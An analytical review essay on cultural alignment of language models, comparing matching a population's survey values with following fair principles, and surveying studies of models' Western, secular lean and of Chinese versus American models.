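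Other national projects go further. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* reports that OpenAI was fine-tuning a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that would use the local dialect and restrict content in line with Emirati law and values. It cites the news site Semafor, whose source said one goal was to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". China requires models to uphold "core socialist values". *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, from the American free-speech organisation FIRE, notes that DeepSeek's models avoid subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen even when people use them in the West.

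Developers have also consulted the public directly. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an early attempt that collected principles only from Americans, through an online deliberation platform, and fine-tuned a model to follow them. For *Collective alignment*, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank sets of four replies to sensitive requests. On average, participants agreed about 80% of the time with the ranking that GPT-5 Thinking derived from the Model Spec. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

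About a third of these participants lived in the United States and all had to read English, so an 80% average is weak evidence about any one country. OpenAI used the results to revise a single set of defaults, adopting some changes and rejecting others. However, it suggested that future work could define several sets.

### When the common opinion is unjust

One objection to matching a population's values is that the population can be wrong. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) compared 19 models with about 40 million human judgements from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Some dilemmas set an executive against a homeless person. If most people in a country would save the executive, a perfectly matched model would too. Jin and colleagues measure the models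 against these judgements, but warn that the judgements describe how people respond, not how a system should act.

Defenders of matching can reply that it should apply only within limits, such as a list of basic rights. OpenAI's ban on persecution is one such limit, since it applies regardless of local opinion. This is a good reply, but defenders who make it concede that something other than public opinion takes priority, and someone then has to justify the limits. Approaches that begin from fair principles are attempts to do so.

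Within such limits, a model can still match its population on many questions. Countries differ over thrift, deference to bosses and how much adults owe their parents, and on many such questions neither side violates anyone's rights. Rejecting public opinion also does not guarantee justice, because the developer's staff have their own prejudices. Nor does leaving a model unchanged after pre-training. Pock and colleagues, despite their doubts about alignment, accept that the society whose writing the model absorbed is unjust, and that mainly oral cultures barely appear in the text.

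### Minorities and dissenters

A model that matches a country's average preferences can also fail many of the people who live there. In all five countries that Zhang and colleagues studied, preferences centred on the balanced replies, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of traditional or secular with survival or self-expression values. A model that always gave the balanced reply would match the average but disappoint everyone in these four groups.

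The obvious alternative is to match groups or individuals, but this is difficult in practice because developers usually learn what people prefer by letting them choose among replies that a model has written. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if all the candidates are secular, nobody can choose a religious one. With ordinary sampling, a set of four replies included a traditional one 15% of the time on average, and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. When the researchers asked a model to write four replies representing diverse values in one go, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

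Developers can thus collect the preferences of people outside the mainstream fairly cheaply, but this doesn't show that fine-tuning on them produces a good match. Even with better data, personalisation would have another drawback, because a dissenter has to reveal her views before a system can match them, and doing so is dangerous in some countries.

### Who chooses the population

Someone has to decide whom a model should match, and the people it is meant to represent rarely make that decision. The Emirati project could aim to match the monarchy's political line, the opinions of Emirati citizens, or the opinions of all the country's residents, most of whom are foreigners. A company that sells to governments has a reason to choose the monarchy's line. OpenAI presents its localisation policy as a response to what it consistently hears "from governments around the world".

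Supporters of matching reply that developers cannot avoid favouring some population, since a single global default does so too, only less openly. If a developer says which population it has matched, people can check and dispute that claim, and those who dislike the result may be able to use another version. OpenAI reportedly plans to keep offering its standard ChatGPT in the Emirates alongside the local one. Having that option protects adults who choose their own software, but it does much less for pupils whose schools choose for them or for people in countries that block the alternatives.

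### Holding a value without wanting an assistant to voice it

The remaining objection to matching models to survey answers is that people may not want a machine to express the beliefs they hold themselves. The think tank The Future of Free Speech (2025) surveyed people in 33 countries in October 2024, about 52,000 of them according to a podcast by FIRE. Averaged over several issues, support for free speech ranged from 54% to 88% across countries. Yet in every country, fewer than half supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. These results are not fully comparable, because the general figure also covers milder kinds of speech. The think tank's director, Jacob Mchangama, offered a closer comparison when he told the journalist Angele Latham that most Americans would allow people to insult the flag, but far fewer would allow it in AI-generated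 content.

The Google survey supports the same conclusion. Respondents named religion and tradition as central to culture more often than anything else, but both were also prominent among the subjects that some respondents wanted generative AI never to represent. A developer who made a model more religious because religion is important to a population could offend the people they hoped to please.

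Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, argue more generally that the same value can lead to different conduct in different settings, and that people's attitudes to AI vary with its purpose. They cite research in which cultural groups wanted different things from AI, especially when the researchers described concrete uses, and in which attitudes to medical and military AI followed distinct patterns. General surveys are therefore a poor guide to what people want from, say, a therapy chatbot. Developers should ask people which values matter for that system, then examine how it behaves in the kinds of conversation its users have with it.

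Their case study tested how GPT-4o behaves when told to respond as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would, using 72 two-option questions from GlobalOpinionQA. In the first condition, the model only picked an option. In the second, it gave its reasoning before picking. In the third, it wrote or spoke in a scenario, such as an editorial, a social media post or a radio interview, and GPT-4 classified the opinion it expressed. Higher scores below mean that the model's answers were more similar to those of the country's population.

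| Country | Picks an option | Reasons first | Scenarios | Scenario replies with no classifiable opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 29% |
| China | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 40% |
| Japan | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 31% |
| India | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 32% |

In all four countries, the match was worst when the model only picked an option. But the differences are modest, and the confidence intervals of the best and worst formats overlap in every country. More strikingly, the last column shows that in about a third of the scenarios, the model took no position that could count for or against a match. The researchers left those replies out of the scores.

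Bravansky and colleagues' experiment does not test their claim that human values depend on the system, which is the more important half of their argument. They compared every format with the same general survey answers and never asked people what they wanted from an AI editorialist or radio guest, so the claim rests on the research they cite.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale come closer to asking that question. They analysed a 2024 dataset in which 1,500 people described in their own words how an AI should behave. The respondents came from 75 countries, but all were English-speaking online workers. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, while 12% asked for some form of customisation, either to the situation or to themselves, and 1% explicitly rejected customisation. Eighteen percent objected to influence or bias, and only 12 people wanted an AI to push a view. Many also distinguished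 between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. The percentages are approximate, because two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately, and someone who did not mention a wish may still have had it.

A defender of matching can accept all this and argue that a model should match a population's wishes about how an assistant should behave, rather than its values. The two will sometimes coincide, as for the respondent who wanted replies in line with his or her religious views. But the best match for a devout population might be an assistant that explains religious teaching accurately without taking sides. People also disagree about what counts as taking sides. Some of those who objected to bias complained of a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others of a "woke/liberal" one, and the same reply could strike one person as neutral and another as biased.

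## The case for fair principles over prevailing opinion

People who will never agree about religion or family life may still agree on how a model they share should treat them. On this view, the model should follow principles that all of them could accept, even when those principles conflict with majority opinion. Gabriel (2020) makes this case in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, relying on the distinction between facts and values. What people believe cannot by itself establish what anyone ought to do, because people can be mistaken. The distribution of survey responses is a fact about what people believe, so even a carefully conducted survey cannot by itself establish what a model ought to do.

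### Six things a model could follow

Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets of alignment.

| Target | What the system does | Why the target is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user literally says | King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means | People sometimes mean to do harm, or act on wrong information |
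| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour suggests they prefer | Behaviour also reflects addiction, malice and low expectations |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and well informed | A rational, well-informed person can still want to hurt somebody |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the user | Stealing may be in someone's interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Somebody has to choose the values, and needs a right to do so |

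Low expectations affect surveys too. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation. If women in some country have learned to expect little say at home, many may tell an interviewer that this is proper, and a model that matched their answers would reinforce the arrangement.

Survey answers about right and wrong come closest to the last target, values. Gabriel accepts that following a community's moral beliefs may be prudent, since shared beliefs help people cooperate. He prefers values to the other targets partly because a moral principle can combine several of them. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle lets people act as they wish unless they harm someone else, so a system that followed it would carry out a user's instructions unless doing so would harm others.

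Choosing the principles is difficult. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to convince everyone else with evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about value. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on those who reject it. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles and considers three options.

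### Three routes to fair principles

One way to find fair principles is to look for ones that people already share. The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for cases where people agree on a principle for different reasons. Human rights are Gabriel's main example. Some people support them because they consider human life sacred, others because they see a contract between state and citizen, and others because rights have helped prevent harm.

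Such a consensus could be national. Gabriel finds it appealing to align a system with the principles of justice that its own society endorses, which is close to matching the values of a population. But he gives three reasons to seek global principles as well: a society may support oppressive practices, decent societies with different principles still come into conflict, and advanced AI may be hard to divide up by country. The last reason looks weaker now that OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to particular countries, although the local versions still share one underlying model and one set of limits.

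Another route is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society. Since nobody can tailor the rules to their own advantage, the result should be fair. Gabriel expects that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would want to keep opportunities for human control and might require AI to benefit the worst-off. They would probably choose different principles for a personal assistant and a system that helps run public services.

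The remaining route is to combine people's actual views. Continuously adding up preferences runs into problems long known in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. Suppose three voters rank three options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so there is no collective ranking to follow. Gabriel is more hopeful about discussing and voting on general principles, because this can make them legitimate as well as reasonable. A vote shows what a majority did accept, which the veil of ignorance can't do because it shows at most what people would accept. Voting brings prevailing opinion back in, but people vote on general rules that will bind them too, rather than on each answer a model gives.

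### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, develop the idea into a contractualist proposal. Contractualism judges rules by whether the people they affect could agree to them. The rival approach is to satisfy everyone's preferences added together, and its main theoretical support is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the AI and every person meet the standard conditions of rational choice and share the same beliefs, and the AI prefers whatever everybody prefers, then the value it places on an outcome x must have the form

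U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where U₁ is the value of x to the first person, w₁ is that person's weight, and so on.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a single number can capture one person's values, let alone be compared with another person's number. They also point out that the preferences developers collect may not be the ones that matter. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but a contractualist could give the copyright holders a veto because the holders have reasonable grounds to reject that preference.

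Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead aligning each system with norms for its role that are negotiated by the people it affects. They suggest that a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, while a general assistant should not assume it knows what its user values, should leave hard choices to the user, and should refuse to help harm others. They offer these norms only as suggestions because they think society should decide them collectively.

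If negotiations fail, developers could use the norms that people would have agreed on, an approach that also avoids the effort of real negotiations. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, each party can simply run its own and lose only the benefit of cooperating. Where it does affect outsiders, disagreement is more dangerous, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer only the hope that people will negotiate at least minimal safety standards, which is a modest answer for the cases where agreement matters most. Their stronger argument is that people will find it easier to agree on some norms than on one scale for weighing everybody's preferences.

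*A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) emphasizes the need to justify an AI system to the parties it affects. It argues that the popular formula that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless leaves out this need and gives too little guidance when a system affects several parties. It holds that the right principles are the ones that fair processes produce.

### Two countries and a marriage

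Imagine a survey that asks whether adults should get their parents' approval before marrying. In country A, 80% say yes, and in country B, 10% do.

No single default answer can match both countries. If a shared model says yes with a probability between 10% and 80%, its earth mover's distances from the two countries always add up to 0.7. If A has more people, minimising the average distance over everyone in both countries gives a probability of exactly 80% rather than a compromise, so the model matches A perfectly and B's opinions have no effect. A developer who wants to match opinion in both countries therefore needs two versions of the model.

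| Request | Matching opinion in A | Matching opinion in B | Following fair principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should adults get their parents' approval? | Usually yes | Usually no | Explains both views without ruling for either |
| A woman asks whether to marry a man her parents reject | Advises her to wait for their approval | Advises her to follow her own wishes | Helps her to weigh both, and leaves the choice to her |
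| Her father asks how to force her to marry someone else | The survey gives no answer | The survey gives no answer | Refuses |
| A family asks how to word a wedding invitation | Follows local custom | Follows local custom | Follows local custom |

The last column follows from the veil of ignorance. Someone choosing without knowing whether they would be the daughter or the father, or in which country, would want protection from force and would have reason to reject a model that always sided with the other person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' norms for an assistant lead to the same replies.

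The two approaches agree about the invitation, and both allow the model to tell the woman how people around her are likely to react. They would probably agree about the father too, because many people who think parents should approve a marriage would still condemn forcing one. But if most people in A supported forced marriage, only a separate limit could stop a matched model from helping the father. The two approaches would also agree on the first request if people in A wanted an assistant that takes no side on such questions.

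They differ most clearly over the woman's request. For systems with few outside effects, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest running a separate model in each country. That would not settle her case, because she disagrees with her own family. A supporter of the majority view in A can also object that leaving the choice to her is not neutral, since the two countries disagree about whether the choice is hers alone.

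### Is there enough agreement to guide an answer?

Broad agreement often rests on vague words. Gabriel cites a review by Jobin and colleagues (2019) of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. The review also found substantive disagreement about what these principles mean and how to apply them. The father and the daughter could both endorse fairness without settling who should decide. Human rights involve a similar trade-off, because rights against violence have wide support but settle few questions, while rights to goods and services would guide more decisions but have less support.

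Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' focus on roles partly answers this objection. Two people may agree on how an assistant should treat its user without agreeing on what makes a good marriage, just as they may agree on the duties of a doctor. A defender of fair principles can also accept that the principles are thin and treat them only as limits on matching prevailing opinion. But if the principles leave most questions open, the model's answers to those questions will still depend on matching.

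### Whose agreement is it?

Theorists disagree about what people behind a veil of ignorance would choose. Suppose two equally large groups use a model, and one possible rule gives them well-being of 10 and 2, while another gives them 5 and 4. Harsanyi assumed that people behind the veil would think themselves equally likely to be anyone and would maximise their expected well-being. They would therefore choose the first rule, which has an average of 6 rather than 4.5. Rawls gave priority to the worst-off, which favours the second rule because its minimum is 4 rather than 2. Neuman (2026) observes in *Justice After Identity* that not knowing who you are does not by itself establish priority for the worst-off.

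The theorist's assumptions may also be cultural. Neuman reviews critics who argue that Rawls's choosers are too detached from their communities, and that ideals of impartiality can let a dominant group present its own standpoint as universal. He adds that a model that constantly appeals to rights, tolerance and equality may express one historically situated morality. Gabriel shares some of this worry, noting that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented in the documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed. He concludes that it may be too early to speak of a global consensus.

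Gabriel replies that human rights have justifications in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, so their content need not belong to any one culture. This argument is convincing for protection from violence, and it supports refusing the father. It is less convincing for leaving the choice of a husband entirely to the woman. Real deliberation across cultures would help more than further thought experiments, and Gabriel calls for an intercultural and inclusive process. Matching opinion also involves moral assumptions. Counting every adult's answer equally is an egalitarian choice, and some societies would give more weight to elders or religious authorities.

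### Who applies the principles?

Even principles that everyone accepts do not determine what a model will do. In fine-tuning, annotators, who may be people or other models, often compare two replies and mark the better one. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied how much freedom this gives annotators. They took two public datasets of such comparisons, one from Anthropic and one known as PKU, and had GPT-4o judge which reply in each pair better fitted each of 21 principles. The principles came from *Collective Constitutional AI* and included avoiding racism and respecting non-Western views.

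For 15–20% of the pairs, at least two principles favoured different replies. For the rest, either no principle favoured a reply or all those that did favoured the same one. When they favoured the same one, human annotators still chose the other reply 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% of the time in PKU. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Neither dataset came with a complete list of its principles, and Anthropic largely let its annotators use their own intuitions, so the annotators were not defying rules they had been given. GPT-4o's judgements of what fits a principle also involve discretion.

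Buyl and colleagues' results on priorities are more worrying. When principles conflicted, they recorded which one each annotator's choice favoured and ranked the principles accordingly. They then compared rankings by the share of pairs of principles in opposite order. Reward models, which developers train to predict annotators' choices, differed from the human annotators on 14% and 21% of pairs in Anthropic's dataset. The two language models fine-tuned with those reward models differed on 71% and 44%. One reward model also gave respect for non-Western views far less priority than the human annotators did. These were small models from 2024, and newer training methods may do better. Still, a developer could publish a principle protecting minority cultures and lose much of its effect in training.

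In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that even a longer or better list could not close the gap. He draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, which holds that the meaning of a general rule becomes definite only when someone applies it to a case. Comparing two prepared replies also hides some of the choices a model makes in use. For example, the model could ask the woman what she wants before advising her, but a dataset in which both prepared replies give advice would not show whether it does.

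Judges also interpret general principles, and people don't conclude from this that a country should do without laws. Buyl and colleagues, like Razeghi, want developers to make discretion open to review, for example by recording why one principle overrode another, much as a judge gives reasons. People could still disagree with the outcome, but they would have something specific to contest. Matching opinion requires at least as much interpretation, since the 80% figure does not determine what a model should write to the woman.

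### Two companies' published values

Companies already choose principles for models used in many countries. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, basing the guidance on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets its boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers. Care includes following relevant social norms, which leaves some room for local custom.

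On the woman's request, the Spec is close to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' ideal of an assistant. It tells the model to help users reflect on things they may have overlooked, but not to treat a decision it predicts they will make as one they have already made (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if models followed the company's own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But making the user's intent the foundation is also a moral choice, and many people in country A would dispute it.

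Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases. That leaves more to discretion. OpenAI has also said that its current models do not fully reflect the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters.

The public input OpenAI has described came before this version. When it released an earlier version, OpenAI reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted to consider much broader input in future. After its later survey in 19 countries, the company itself decided which changes to adopt. It is unclear whether the public had any part in choosing the five values.

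Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. Buyl and colleagues quote an earlier account of the training, in which Anthropic explained that the model used one principle at a time to criticise its own replies or compare two of them. This did not settle which principle should take priority when principles conflicted. The public input came through the American experiment *Collective Constitutional AI*, which trained a separate model, so its participants were not voting on the constitution of Anthropic's products.

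*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to draw up a constitution from many more people's views. A language model writes candidate principles based on people's statements about how AI should behave and their reasons for preferring one reply to another. The method then groups similar candidates, summarises each group and selects the best. The reasons matter because a choice alone can be misleading. In one example, an annotator preferred the longer of two replies to a nonsense question because it was less dismissive. A program given only the choice might have inferred a principle favouring detail.

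Participants preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from choices alone, both for themselves and for widespread use. The method groups people's general statements in a way meant to keep different sets of values represented. But it then favours the statements closest to the centre of all the others, as a rough proxy for consensus, which could bring prevailing opinion back into the choice of principles.

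## The case for reading survey answers as a cultural orientation

A developer needs to know which way a model's answers lean now, whether the model should match a population or follow fair principles. Many researchers believe that surveys can reveal this. Their best argument is that different teams have put different questions to different models, and the default answers have repeatedly been closest to those of Western, liberal or well-educated people. Random errors would make models lean in different directions, so such a consistent lean needs an explanation in the models themselves.

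### Which Americans?

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tested whether models' answers lean towards particular groups within one country. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls of Americans, then compared each model's response distribution with those of the whole US sample and of 60 demographic groups. Their score is 1 minus the normalised earth mover's distance, averaged over the questions, so a perfect match scores 1.

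No model represented the public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general population than any model was. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

Models that had only been through pre-training most closely resembled moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people on low incomes. OpenAI's fine-tuned models were closer to liberal, well-off, well-educated and less religious people.

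| Group | davinci (pre-training only) | text-davinci-003 (fine-tuned with human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The gaps between groups are small compared with the fall in every score. Scores fell partly because the fine-tuned model, text-davinci-003, typically put over 99% of its probability on a single option, which the earth mover's distance penalises. When Santurkar and colleagues instead compared the model with each group's most common answers, its answers were close to those of liberals and moderates.

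The measure may distort the results for the other models too. Ada, one of the smallest models, had the best score for every income and ideological group. If poorer Americans' answers are more evenly spread over the options, a weak model that answers almost at random would look closest to them. The shift towards liberals is harder to explain this way, because text-davinci-003 hardly ever spread its answers.

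### Which countries?

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison worldwide. They built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,203 Pew questions and 353 World Values Survey questions, and asked one Anthropic model the questions in three ways.

With no country named, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. But they could still differ widely from Americans' answers. When surveys asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy. The model gave that answer a probability of 1.35%, so it differed from Russians in the same direction as Americans did, but by much more.

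The second method was to ask how someone from a particular country would respond. The model's answers then most resembled those of the named country, though they sometimes exaggerated its views. About 31% of Russians, and a similar share of Americans, call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model chose that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked about a Russian. In the third method, the researchers translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The answers stayed closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of speakers of these languages.

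*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared an OpenAI GPT model with more than 94,000 people in 65 nations. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model to each World Values Survey question and kept 262 variables. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

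Atari and colleagues also calculated how closely the model's answers matched the average answers in each country. The match tended to be weaker for countries that are culturally more distant from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 across 49 nations (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). It tended to be closer for countries that score higher on the United Nations' Human Development Index, with a correlation of 0.85. They describe the model's psychology as WEIRD, a common abbreviation for Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic.

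Two of their tests did not measure opinions. In one, the model had to say which two of three things go together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo and hair are connected by use. People in WEIRD societies choose the category more often, and the model did so about as often as people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other, the researchers asked the model how an average person might complete sentences starting with "I am". It mostly gave personal characteristics, as WEIRD people do, whereas people elsewhere more often mention family and social roles. These results are valuable because a quirk in the wording of the World Values Survey cannot explain them.

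Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and 2024, on the Inglehart-Welzel map. All five favoured self-expression values. GPT-3.5 Turbo was closest to Sweden and GPT-4 Turbo to the Netherlands, while Jordan was the furthest country from every model whose distances they list. The models differed more on the axis from traditional to secular values, with no trend over time.

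Naming a country in the prompt reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the 107 countries and territories from 2.42 to 1.57, and brought it closer to 71% of them. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland. GPT-4o's default answers resembled those of Finns, but the model did not reproduce them when asked to answer as a Finn. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's downloadable model. Its default answers leaned towards the West, and naming a country only partly corrected this.

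These studies are not fully independent. Of the four from 2023, three rely on the World Values Survey, three test OpenAI models, and Esin Durmus worked on two. The argument from repetition is therefore stronger when it includes other kinds of evidence, such as the category test and Zhang and colleagues' finding that chatbots' ordinary replies lean towards secular and self-expression values.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) adds evidence from advice by newer models, including Claude and GPT-5.4. The researchers scored how individualist the advice was and compared it with local survey answers. The advice was too individualist by 1.85 points for Nigeria, 0.82 for India and 0.68 for Germany, but too collectivist by 0.43 for Japan. The Nigerian and Indian results fit the usual pattern. The Japanese result suggests the models also relied on an outdated picture of Japan, where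 survey answers are now fairly individualist.

One exception is a study by Masoud and colleagues (2025), cited by Asseri and Asseri, in which GPT-4's answers to Hofstede's questionnaire matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones. Many of Hofstede's questions concern work, whereas the map depends heavily on religion, sexuality and personal freedom. A model could lean towards the West on those subjects but not on work.

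### Inferring values from choices

Even given all these results, the answers could still be unrelated habits picked up from different texts. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' preferences are consistent with one another. They described 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply.

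The researchers then estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that expresses how strongly the model favours it. They assumed that this number varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts a difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%. A program adjusts the means and standard deviations until the formula reproduces the observed choices as closely as possible.

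Suppose a model compares x and y 20 times, with each listed first half the time, and chooses x 17 times, or 85% of the time. If the square root in the formula equals 1, the mean utility of x must be 1.04 higher than that of y. If the model also chooses y over z 70% of the time, the mean utility of y must be 0.52 higher than that of z. The gap between x and z is then 1.56, so the model should choose x over z about 94% of the time. If it mostly chooses z instead, no set of utilities can fit all three results well.

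When some models have no clear preference between two options, they keep answering "A" or keep answering "B" whatever the order. To avoid mistaking this common habit for a preference, Mazeika and colleagues present the options in both orders and average the results. Each option then gets 50%, which they interpret as indifference.

The fit improved as models became more capable. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. These models also named the option with the highest utility on more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. GPT-4o's ranking of outcomes changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages or relabelled the options.

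Their most striking results are "exchange rates" between lives. The researchers varied the number of lives N in each country and fitted the curve

U(N) = a × ln N + b

separately for each country. To find how many American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life, set the two curves equal:

N = exp( (b_Japan − b_US) ÷ a_US )

For GPT-4o, the answer was about ten. It also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. In a similar comparison of religions, it valued about ten Christian lives the same as one atheist life.

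These rates can make a mild preference look extreme. If a_US is only 0.2, so that the number of lives barely affects the utility, and b_Japan is 0.46 higher than b_US, the exchange rate is exp(2.3), or about 10. But if the square root in the choice formula is again 1, this model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 68% of the time. So a ten-to-one exchange rate does not show that a model would reliably sacrifice nine Americans to save one Japanese person.

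Coherent choices are evidence that a model's answers are not a random collection of habits, but they do not show that its preferences belong to any population. The exchange rates also show that a model can give survey answers resembling those of Westerners without favouring Western people. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* makes related comparisons of public figures, companies and countries, and reports clear differences in which ones models favour.

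### Do models built outside the West share the lean?

If the lean came from American developers, Chinese models should not have it. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) points out that nearly all the evidence had come from American models. It describes one exception, a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which two Chinese models gave collectivist answers and two American models gave individualist ones. However, that study's only human benchmark was 30 Chinese university students. The 2025 paper concludes the opposite, that American values persist in Chinese models.

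Most results from 2026 are consistent with reading survey answers as a cultural orientation. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), every model, including Alibaba's Qwen, fell near the secular and self-expression corner of the map. The models moved further into that corner when they had to choose between two courses of action in a dilemma. The direct answers are weaker evidence, because 40% of Qwen's were a 5 or a 6 on a ten-point scale. Nguyen and Ahmad also found that every model they could place on the map, including the Chinese ones, was in the self-expression half.

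The Economist tested 25 leading models with World Values Survey questions in 2026. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes and discusses the results. Most models leaned the same way as Western democracies, but were generally more secular and more focused on self-expression than those countries. xAI's Grok models shared the emphasis on personal freedom but gave more traditional answers than nearly all countries. A model can therefore lean Western without answering like the people of any Western country.

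The investor Tunguz (2026) noticed that a developer's home country predicted little in the same data. The Chinese model Qwen was next to Google's Gemini, and DeepSeek's R1, also Chinese, was almost identical to GPT-4o. Another DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, was far from R1, so two models from one company can differ more than a Chinese and an American model.

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) offers contrary evidence. It estimated Hofstede scores for American models working in English and Chinese models working in Chinese. Qwen's scores were close to China's on all dimensions, but DeepSeek's score for power distance was low, like those of the American models. One explanation the paper considers is that DeepSeek built its model for an international audience. Working in Chinese may also account for part of Qwen's match with China.

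Some differences between Chinese and Western models may have little to do with culture. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) asked DeepSeek and four Western models how acceptable various actions were. DeepSeek differed most from the others when the scenarios were in Mandarin and involved institutional subjects such as corruption and governance. The researchers attribute this to content moderation. If they are right, the difference reflects what the authorities allow a model to write, which may differ from what Chinese people believe.

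A developer's nationality is also a poor guide to a model's training. Qwen-SEA-LION, the Singaporean model in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), is a version of Alibaba's Qwen, as its name indicates. Its answers could reflect Alibaba's choices as well as those of its Singaporean developers.

### Training text, annotators or developers?

Researchers have proposed three main sources for the lean, each implying different predictions: the pre-training text, the people who rate replies during fine-tuning, and the developer's own instructions and methods.

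| Main source of the lean | Before fine-tuning | If only the annotators change | If only the pre-training text changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Already present | Little effect | Answers move towards the views in the new text |
| Annotators' values | Weak or absent | Answers move towards the new annotators' views | Little effect |
| Developer's instructions and methods | Weak or absent | Little effect | Little effect |

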